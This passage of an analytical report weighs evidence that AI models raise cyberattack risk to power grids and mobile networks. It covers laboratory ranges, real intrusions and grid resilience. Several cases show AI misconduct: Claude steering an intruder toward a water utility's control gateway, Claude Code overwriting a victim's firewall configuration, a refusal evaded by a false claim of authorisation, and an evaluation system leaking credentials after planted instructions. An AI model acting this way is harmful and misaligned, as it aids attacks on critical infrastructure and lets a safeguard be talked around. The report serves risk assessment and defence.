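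A 2025 contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company, gave similar evidence of models' industrial knowledge. Its puzzles were set in simulated industrial environments. *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a paper by Alias Robotics, reports that the company's automated agent solved 32 of the 34 challenges, led the contest for an hour and finished in the top ten. This is Alias Robotics' account of its own product, and contest puzzles are designed to have a solution.

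### Real industrial equipment in a laboratory

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published results from a testbed with real industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated network in Virginia that stood in for a factory. The network had hundreds of IT and industrial devices, including controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, separated into zones as in a working plant. The testers gave the AI models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or source code.

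The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it. Most of the work involved the devices' own protocols and default passwords, which a skilled engineer could also have used. Help Net Security describes the main change as speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists several days. That comparison appears to be general, not based on a timed test on the same equipment.

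The test of the SCADA platform bears most directly on electricity grids, which rely on the same kind of software. An AI model first changed the wrong version of the operators' display. When that had no effect, it found the version in use and replaced what the control room saw. It also found that one gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An intruder there could send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time, which is the deep kind of intrusion described in the risk model.

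InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that firewalls, network separation and protection software on individual machines delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control-only setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found another method or route, but a local-control setting costs little and does not depend on recognising an attack.

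The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a vulnerability or causing a physical effect, so the tests do not show fully independent attacks. This requirement would be little obstacle to a criminal, who could simply approve every request. The findings are preliminary, and Booz Allen did not name the two models. The models met eight objectives, but that count does not give a success rate because it leaves out how many attempts each objective took. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells cybersecurity services. The tests are still stronger evidence about industrial equipment than Cooling Tower, because physical machinery responded.

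A factory testbed has no power flows to balance, and the effects of a motor starting at the wrong time do not spread as those of a transmission line fault can. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy testbed, could come closer to a grid. The department's energy cybersecurity office, CESER, built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and operational technology, and announced it in July 2026 (CESER, 2026).

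### Planning an attack on a grid

An intruder who can operate substation devices still has to decide which one to target. Two studies tested whether language models can help with that decision, but neither had the models carry out an attack.

Frenos, a security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. The study consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best non-American open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of these models.

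The gap more likely reflects a difference in capability than a difference in security safeguards, which is Yeni Şafak's interpretation. Stronger safeguards would make a model refuse more requests and so succeed less often, which is the opposite of the result. If capability is the cause, the gap may close as open-weight models improve. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately also does not have to get past a provider's monitoring.

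A workable plan does not guarantee a successful attack. Frenos gave the models information about the systems, and some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. The company says its study does not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. It advises operators to separate networks, restrict remote access and watch for unusual activity, which would make sense even if attackers did not use AI.

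*LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices of target with a physical simulation. The researchers gave three small open-weight models a description of a standard 14-bus test grid and the routers that connect its control equipment. Each model listed threats to the routers, matched them to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, ranked the most critical points, and proposed a path from a router to an important bus.

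To check the rankings, the researchers simulated the failure of each router and bus in turn and scored the damage with

I(n) = w₁ × L(n) + w₂ × D_p(n) + w₃ × D_c(n)

L(n) is the share of customers' demand that goes unserved after point n fails. D_p(n) and D_c(n) are the efficiency losses in the power network and the communication network, and the w values are weights. The models did not receive these scores.

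Without the threat-listing step, the models' three most critical routers overlapped with the simulation's top three by about a third. With it, the overlap rose to between two thirds and 100%, depending on the model. For buses, the models' top seven matched about 85% of the simulation's top seven, but picking seven of the 14 buses at random would match half of them on average.

The proposed paths agreed less well with the researchers' reference method, which combines estimated cyber risk with the simulated damage. At best, 48% were identical to one of its paths. Some of that agreement may arise because the reference method also relies on the kind of threat reports that the models wrote.

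Elshazly and colleagues emphasise speed. A model needed 40 to 90 seconds for each path, compared with about 350 seconds for the reference method, of which the simulation took 180. But saving five minutes would matter little to an attacker who has spent weeks getting into a utility. The models would be more useful to someone who cannot run such a simulation, though that person would still need a map of the grid and its communication network, which the models were given. Real grids have thousands of buses, and the researchers leave larger systems for future work. The test grid is widely published, so it may also have appeared in the models' training data, which would make the task easier than it would be on an unfamiliar network.

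### Getting in from outside

AISI's ranges give the agent a starting point inside the network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark from Fudan University in China, also tests how agents get in. The first part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and the agent receives only each application's address. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers, and the agent has to spread from an entry point.

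The best of the six combinations of model and agent software tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. More concrete hints raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints can include the addresses of vulnerable pages for the web applications, and a map of the connections or the known flaws for the networks. An attacker who learned such details elsewhere, from a leaked document or an earlier break-in, would therefore succeed more often with the same model.

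The 16.1% rate corresponds to about 18 vulnerabilities, an average of just over one per application. Even a low rate could matter for access, because an attacker may need only one vulnerability that the defender has not dealt with.

The agents were unreliable at breaking into networks and at spreading through them. They often missed hidden entry points in the web applications, gave different results in repeated runs and failed at long sequences of steps inside the networks. They also set off honeypots (decoy systems that alert the defender to an intruder) and left warning signs where defences were active. Some, however, altered their malicious code to get past protection software on the target computers. Agents also found flaws that the researchers had not included in the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program, that let an attacker write files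 to the computer.

The benchmark contains no industrial equipment, and the Fudan results predate the GPT-6 Astra models. The results are most useful as a record of which tasks were hard for agents in mid-2026, such as finding hidden entry points and staying unnoticed.

### Stronger protections, but no defenders

AISI built a much harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on its computers and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

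Two models had solved the simulation by December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions.

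Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, an attacker with a modest budget could afford many attempts, since a hundred would cost less than $17,000.

The tests still leave out much of what a real attacker would face:

- The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
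- AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- An error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing computer. They had no login credentials, but AISI classes the starting point as one of assumed compromise.
- AISI switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation.
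- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services.

AISI did not test how much a human expert could add by steering the model, or what a larger budget would do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But Haigh also wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

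Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports the second point. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the simulated network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same, 52% and 51%, in tasks that required avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. This does not contradict the Zero Energy result, because the tests used different targets. Together, the tests suggest that the models have improved faster at breaking in than at hiding.

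Staying hidden matters in an attack on an electricity grid, because defenders have several chances to notice an intruder moving from the office network to the control network. They have this advantage only if someone is monitoring the networks, so a small utility with no security staff at night may resemble AISI's undefended ranges more than Irregular's hardened targets.

Zero Energy has no industrial part, so it does not show how the Astra models would do on Cooling Tower. The Astra models would probably finish Cooling Tower more often than Mythos Preview did, because office IT stopped the early version of Mythos Preview.

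Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptical objection that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matches Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the skills, because providers restrict and monitor their models, attackers take time to adopt new tools, and victims do not report every intrusion. Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder had used commercial AI to identify a Mexican water utility's management interface, so at least some attackers already use the models for reconnaissance.

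### What carries over to mobile networks

None of these tests includes a 5G core, a base station or a radio controller. The results for office networks still apply to part of a mobile operator's business, because its staff use ordinary computers and accounts and its core is also software. An agent that can take over a simulated company's administrator accounts has done, in simulation, much of what an intruder would need to do to approach the core's management systems, which the BSI's analysis singles out for their reach.

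The results for industrial equipment carry over less well to 5G. Many industrial devices accept commands without checking who sent them, which helped the models in Booz Allen's laboratory. The 5G specifications require authentication at many of the corresponding points, though operators do not always enable every protection. CritBench is a closer parallel. The models it tested understood a specialised standard but had trouble producing correctly formatted messages until they had suitable functions. Telecom protocols are also specialised and extensively documented, so a similar pattern is plausible, but no comparable benchmark has tested it.

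An agent could also look for flaws in 5G software or in the specifications themselves. The discovery in ComfyUI shows that current models can find unknown flaws in open-source programs, and several 5G cores are open source, including the five already known to let a smartphone reach internal components. Researchers found that weakness without relying on AI. A list of suspected flaws would not show that a language model could find such weaknesses unaided, because models can misread a specification or report a harmless irregularity as a weakness. Each report needs to be tested on running software and confirmed by the developers, and it reduces the risk only once operators install a fix.

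The direct evidence for AI-driven attacks is therefore much stronger for industrial control than for 5G. For an attack on a mobile operator, that evidence covers only the route through the office network, and claims about the later steps are based on argument.

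## Real intrusions: where AI was used and where it was not

Real attacks provide weaker evidence than laboratory tests that AI threatens power and phone networks. Intruders have used AI models inside the office networks of utilities and energy companies, but there is no public case of AI helping anyone cut off electricity or mobile service. The attacks that cut off power either happened before useful language models existed or have no reported link to AI.

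### The Mexican water utility

In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an unknown intruder's files. The intruder had spent about two months attacking Mexican government organisations, and in January broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Water utilities run their pumps with the same kinds of controllers and SCADA software as electricity grids, so Gambit asked Dragos to examine that part of the case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts found in more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

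The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on published techniques. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working system in two days.

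SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the intruder asked Claude to explore the utility's internal network but did not ask it to look for industrial systems. Claude found a server that passed data between the industrial equipment and the office network, and recognised it as a gateway to the control systems. It rated the server as valuable because the utility was critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. It noticed that a single password protected the gateway's web page. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses.

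Every guess failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems or learned anything about how they operated. The case is therefore real-world evidence for only part of the access step. A correct guess would have given the intruder access to a platform used to monitor and control equipment, but the intruder might still have lacked permission to operate a pump.

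In Dragos' view, AI made the intrusion faster but introduced no industrial techniques that were new to specialists. Work that used to take days or weeks took hours, and Claude identified the gateway within hours of getting into the office network.

The choice of target may matter more than the speed. Anyone who searched for the gateway's name could have learned what it was, but this intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment, and the model suggested attacking it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that ordinary network intruders far outnumber those who know industrial systems, so models that point out these systems could lead many more people to them. In the risk model, that would mean more attempts, mostly by people with little idea of what to do next. One case cannot show how often models make such suggestions, or how often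 intruders without AI notice the same kind of server.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes from the case that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that operators also need monitoring, although the password appears to have held in this intrusion. Its marketing also calls the case the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", but its analysts found that the intruder never got into that environment. Dragos did write that it had not seen AI carry out industrial attacks on its own, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably have left out. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, reaches a similar view but relies on Dragos' post rather than a separate investigation.

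The size of the wider campaign is disputed. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's count of nine government agencies, while Dragos counts 11 organisations. Gambit also reported the theft of 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, dead people or duplicates. According to SC Media, the tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. These disputes hardly affect the evidence on the water utility, which comes from the intruder's own files.

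Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, discusses the Mexican campaign alongside activity elsewhere from June 2026, in which attackers also used several language models, partly to solve technical problems during their intrusions.

### Intrusions at energy companies

Gambit also investigated a suspected ransomware operator who broke into six organisations in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. The operator instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran commands on the victims' networks, picked out the most valuable servers and wrote malicious scripts.

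At the Australian utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the firewall's whole configuration, edited the file and uploaded it. The firewall then became unreachable. Help Net Security presents this as a mistake by the AI and describes no effect on energy supply.

Laboratory tests hardly measure the risk of this kind of accident, because they score whether an agent reaches its goal and not what it breaks on the way. An intruder who wants a ransom usually has no reason to disrupt a control network, but the intruder's agent may disrupt one by editing equipment it does not fully understand, for instance by disabling a firewall that carries the control room's connection to its substations. Nobody has reported such a case.

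In another intrusion, the same operator easily got around Claude's refusal. Claude had stopped after recognising a live system whose owner had not clearly authorised the work. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission to test the target, and Claude carried on.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. At one energy company, these intruders claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

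If true, the claim would matter for the balance between generation and consumption, because switching many chargers at once could change demand faster than forecasts predict. But criminals demanding money have a reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic presents control of the chargers as the intruders' claim and does not give the number of chargers.

Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, that ran many AI agents in parallel and targeted about fifty organisations. The targets included the energy sector, but the successful intrusions Anthropic details were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency.

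Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also involve weaker models than the strongest in the laboratory tests. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, and the Australian intruder used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recorded intrusions therefore provide little evidence of what an intruder could do with a model that can finish AISI's ranges.

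### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Energy and two other agencies warned of an active threat to a widely used family of Siemens PLCs. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who search for controllers that are reachable from the internet, outdated or poorly protected. The attackers then use scripts written with AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring software. These scripts can read and change a controller's memory and the program it runs.

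Energy is one of the six sectors the agencies list as most targeted, and NSA (2026) specifies in its press release that this means both generation and distribution. The agencies think the attackers are probably conducting reconnaissance. The attackers learn how a site works by reading data from its controllers, and they refine their tools so that they can disrupt operations later.

The agencies say the attackers already change controllers' memory, but treat changes that would disrupt a plant as a future step. They do not make clear whether the attackers made the existing changes on working equipment or on their own devices. Changes to working equipment would be field evidence for the influence step. The agencies give no number of victims, name no attacker and describe no resulting damage.

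The agencies also do not show how they know that AI wrote the scripts. In the Mexican case, investigators had the intruder's own files, including records of the work with Claude. The agencies may have equally good evidence, such as intercepted messages or records from an AI company, and may be withholding it to protect their sources. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have such evidence or judged only by the style of the code, which would make the claim much weaker because people copy and reuse AI-written code.

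The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurement. The attackers combined AI-written scripts with a public software library for Siemens controllers. The library probably helped them much as the ready-made functions helped the models in CritBench.

Two months later, *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reviewed the warning. It still relied on the agencies' account and named no victims or culprits. It mainly observed that defenders already know this route. An attacker still has to reach the controller and get past a weak password or an unpatched flaw, and a utility that monitors the traffic to its controllers can see the scripts at work. The agencies also recommend such monitoring and list Dragos' product as one example, so the advice in the Mexican case has support from outside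 the company.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* discusses the warning alongside attacks linked to Iran, including one in July 2026 on 30 community water systems in Minnesota. It also reports that nobody has identified the attackers behind the Siemens activity, so a connection is a guess.

### Attacks on power systems without a known AI role

Intruders have been disrupting electricity systems for more than ten years. These attacks show what skilled teams can do without AI, which is the baseline for judging any danger AI adds.

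| Incident | What the intruders did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Took over control-room computers at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Used malware that sent commands to breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | Damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms and tried to erase computers at a heat and power plant | Operators lost remote contact with the farms, but customers kept their power |
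| Britain, July 2026 | Not published | One small generator was offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on national supply |

In 2015 the intruders spent months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks before cutting the power. They opened the breakers with the operators' own software, erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

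The 2016 attack was more automated because its malware, Industroyer, could send valid commands in several grid protocols without a person operating it. A 2019 analysis by Dragos found that the malware had also tried to disable protective relays, apparently so that equipment would be unprotected when staff restored the power, but errors in the code made this part fail. The attackers may therefore have intended lasting physical damage rather than an hour's outage.

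Those errors suggest one way AI could make a similar attack more dangerous. A model that could test the code against an emulated relay might have found them, though no investigator has reported AI being used this way in a real attack.

US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over a series of attacks that included both Ukrainian blackouts. The same group, usually called Sandworm, tripped breakers again in October 2022 during a wave of missile strikes, this time using software already installed on the control system. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* reports that Sandworm has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's grid since the start of the war and is the suspected culprit in Poland.

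The security firm ESET pointed to Sandworm as the group behind the Polish attack, but Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, traced the infrastructure used in it to a different Russian group. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written part of a data-erasing script used against a manufacturing company in the same wave of attacks. That suspicion does not extend to the damage at the wind and solar farms, where the intruders got in through weak passwords and badly protected remote access.

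The farms kept generating electricity after they lost contact with the operators. A coordinated attack on many small sites can still be serious, because an operator who cannot see or control the sites' output is less able to correct a mismatch between supply and demand.

Most public information about the British generator comes from unnamed sources who spoke to *The Telegraph*. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. A government spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*, said the wider energy system was never at risk. Sources blamed hackers linked to Iran. Nobody has published how the intruders got in, whether they shut the generator down or staff did so as a precaution, or what took four days to repair.

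The Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016 took place before language models could write useful code, so the attackers could not have had the kind of AI help available today. The method used in the British case is unknown, so AI may or may not have been involved.

American agencies also reported attacks on industrial controllers in April 2026 by actors affiliated with Iran. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the actors targeted controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and in some cases altered the controllers' project files and the data on operators' screens. TechRadar reports that the attacks hit water and energy systems. ExecutiveGov mentions no use of AI in them. The attacks are evidence from real systems that intruders can falsify what operators see, which Booz Allen's models later did in a laboratory.

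### Intrusions into telephone companies

The best-known intrusions into mobile operators were for spying. A group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and came to public attention in the autumn of 2024. The group took call records, gained access to some calls and messages of politically prominent people, and reached the systems operators use for court-ordered wiretaps. By December the White House had counted nine affected companies, and US officials could not say with confidence that the companies had removed the intruders.

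Agencies from 13 countries published a fuller technical account in August 2025. They found that the group had succeeded mainly by exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and had changed device settings to keep its access. They had not seen it use previously unknown flaws, and they reported no use of AI and no disruption of phone service.

Salt Typhoon shows that determined intruders can gain and keep deep access to an operator's network, which is stronger evidence for the access step than any of the xApp experiments. Intruders who control backbone routers could probably also interrupt traffic, though this group is not known to have tried. The group targeted routers and wiretap systems, and no published account involves a radio controller or the core's analytics function.

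The closest public case of AI use against telephone companies comes from Vietnam. Anthropic (2025) reported that a Chinese actor used Claude for nine months in operations against Vietnamese critical infrastructure and "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped recover passwords, analysed the results and advised on how to move through networks. It assisted in 12 of the 14 categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

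Anthropic could see what the actor asked Claude to do but not everything that happened on the victims' networks, which may explain its cautious wording. It judged that the actor's purpose was probably to collect intelligence. The actor already had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so it might have compromised the telecom operators without Claude, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic describes no attempt to disrupt phone service or reach 5G equipment.

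### No public case of a network's own model being misled

No public case shows an attacker misleading a machine-learning model that a mobile network or electricity grid relies on. Such models include the interference classifiers and traffic-steering xApps in radio controllers, analytics in the 5G core, detectors that check grid measurements, and models that forecast wind or demand.

Prompt injection of the kind that Li and colleagues tested on simulated grid assistants has worked in a real attack in another industry. Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an automated system that an AI vendor used to run evaluations. The system followed the instructions and disclosed the credentials it held, including keys to several AI companies' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

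A utility or operator that let a language-model assistant read outside text and gave it valuable credentials would have a similar weakness. But as long as most grid assistants are still in trials, attackers have many better targets elsewhere.

Apart from forecasting models, few of these models are in routine use, which probably explains much of the absence of recorded attacks on them. The attacks on Ukraine's grid suggest that even where a model exists, an intruder with access to the control system would find it easier to open breakers directly. The effect of doing so is known, whereas misleading a forecast has an uncertain effect that operators may correct in time.

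### What under-reporting could hide

An attack on a learned model could easily escape notice, because a wrong forecast looks like bad weather data and a missed jammer looks like a radio equipment fault. To confirm manipulation, an investigator would need the exact inputs the model received and an independent record of what they should have been. An operator that keeps only the outputs could not establish afterwards what had happened.

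The silence is weak evidence if few cases would become public. Suppose each successful attack independently has a probability q of being discovered and published. The chance that none of k attacks becomes public is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 0.2, an invented figure, five attacks would all stay hidden about 33% of the time and twenty attacks only about 1% of the time. If q is 0.02, twenty attacks would all stay hidden 67% of the time. The value of q depends on the harm. A large blackout attracts an official inquiry, so a hidden campaign of attacks that cause blackouts is very unlikely. Small losses of money, slightly slower mobile data or a few unnecessary reserve purchases could go unexplained for years.

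Small operators may be another gap, because Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, told TechRadar that smaller energy companies may not meet the thresholds for mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. Huntress sells security services, but the British case gives his point some support. Although the operator reported that incident to the National Cyber Security Centre, the public learned of it from a newspaper's sources.

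The use of AI as a tool is probably undercounted for a different reason. A controller receives the same messages whether a person or a model wrote the script that sends them. Investigators learned about AI in the Mexican case from the intruder's files, and Anthropic learned about the Vietnamese case from activity on its service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. Some intruders use keys stolen from legitimate customers, and Anthropic notes that their activity then appears to come from the keys' owners.

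Some pressures instead encourage exaggeration. Security companies gain attention from the word "AI", criminals exaggerate what they control, and an AI company that publishes misuse cases also advertises how capable its models are. The evidence is strongest when investigators hold the attacker's own records, as in Mexico, where the records showed that the intruder failed to get past a password. The Siemens warning describes a more serious threat to electricity, but the public evidence for it is weaker. Records of what the scripts did on working controllers, or of how the agencies traced them to AI, would help most in judging how serious the threat is.

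## From a compromised component to a blackout or a loss of mobile service

When the small British generator went offline for four days in July 2026, other power stations made up for it. Grids and mobile networks lose parts every day through breakdowns and bad weather, and engineers plan for it. In the chain of probabilities from access to harm, those plans determine how likely the safeguards are to fail. They work best against single, random failures, but an attacker can cause several failures at once or wait until the system is already under strain.

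### How a grid survives a fault

Transmission operators follow a rule called N-1, under which the grid must keep working after the sudden loss of any one major element, such as a line or a power station. Suppose two parallel lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. Together they could carry 2,000, but the operator limits the total flow to 1,000 so that either line can carry all of it if the other fails.

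The rule protects well against one wrong decision about one line, but much less against an intruder who opens many breakers at once, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015. It also relies on control room staff knowing the true flows. If false readings hide a heavily loaded line, staff may believe they have a margin that no longer exists.

Grid operators hold reserves to cover a sudden loss of generation. EU rules require the fastest reserve in continental Europe to cover a loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly two large nuclear reactors failing together. The countries on the shared grid share this reserve, so power stations in all of them respond to a loss in any one. If the grid's frequency keeps falling, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest.

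Protective relays act within a fraction of a second on their own measurements, so an attacker who misleads a model in the control room cannot stop them. But relays are designed to put protecting equipment ahead of maintaining supply, and when a relay correctly disconnects an overloaded line, the power that line carried shifts to other lines. Staff can still operate breakers by hand if the utility has enough people who know how.

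### How a mobile network limits a wrong decision

In towns, several cells usually cover the same spot, and a phone that loses its connection searches for another without waiting for the radio controller. This preserves coverage better than data speed. In the emulated attack on a power-saving rApp by Gajjar and colleagues, the remaining cell took over the phones but became overloaded. A remote village with a single mast has no such backup.

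The O-RAN specifications also require a base station to keep serving phones if the controller fails, though it loses the functions that only the controller provides. This requirement does not help when a working controller sends a valid command based on falsified data.

An operator therefore also needs limits in the base station itself, such as a minimum number of active cells or a cap on handovers per minute. It can also keep a simple rule ready to replace a learned model. In the steering simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the attacked model served the worst-connected users less well than a rule that chose the strongest signal, so switching to the rule would have helped. The researchers did not test such a switch, and an operator would first have to notice that the model was doing badly.

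A mobile operator is more likely to lose service across a whole country through a failure in its core or backbone, which every region shares, than through an xApp that steers phones in one district. In July 2022 an error during an upgrade at the Canadian operator Rogers overloaded its core routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day. No attacker or AI was involved. The masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry emergency calls instead of trying a competitor's.

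### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, it was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first in which rising voltage drove the cascade. After the first investigation report, ENTSO-E's board chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack (The Sun Malaysia). The expert panel's final report instead blamed a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

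ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces those factors. Spain was short of equipment that would hold down a rising voltage by absorbing more reactive power:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
- Conventional power stations had to follow their instructions only 75% of the time, and paid no penalty for missing them.
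- Staff switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations by an agreed procedure that also reduced the flow on some lines. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, so this raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but the upper limit of that range was close to the level at which power plants disconnect to protect themselves.

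| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and made the next plant disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected. Load shedding then started as designed, but it could not stop the overvoltage. Load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers further reduces the load on the lines.

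The three losses in the table add up to 2,010 megawatts, and Power Peak Digest gives a total of more than 2,500. Both figures are below the 3,000 megawatts that the reserves cover. Reserves replace missing power, but here the grid needed something to absorb reactive power. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to its consequences when the grid is already fragile. An attacker who knew the grid was fragile could do more damage with a smaller loss, but would need good information about the grid's condition and would have to be in position at that hour.

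Only 24 seconds passed between the first loss in the table and the separation from France, which matters for any plan that relies on human supervision. Staff had reactors in reserve but no time to connect them. The separation probably helped to contain the damage, since the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

The panel found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so no single company's mistake explains the blackout. These shared weaknesses resemble the common-cause failures in Xia's simulations. An intruder could deliberately create such a weakness by altering many plants' settings in the same way, but nobody is known to have done so.

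### Power and telecoms depend on each other

The blackout also shut down much of the mobile network. Radio sites switched to batteries, and service failed gradually through the afternoon as the batteries ran down. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, saw internet traffic fall within about five hours to roughly a tenth of normal in Portugal and a fifth in Spain. That drop includes homes and offices whose routers had no power, so it overstates the loss of mobile coverage.

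A site that draws 3 kilowatts and has a 12 kilowatt-hour battery (invented but plausible figures) can run for four hours. Digital Substation reports that restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, so such a site would have needed a battery three or four times as large, or a generator. An operator can also make batteries last longer by switching off spare cells. The rApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked does this job, and its wrong decisions would do more harm during a blackout than at other times.

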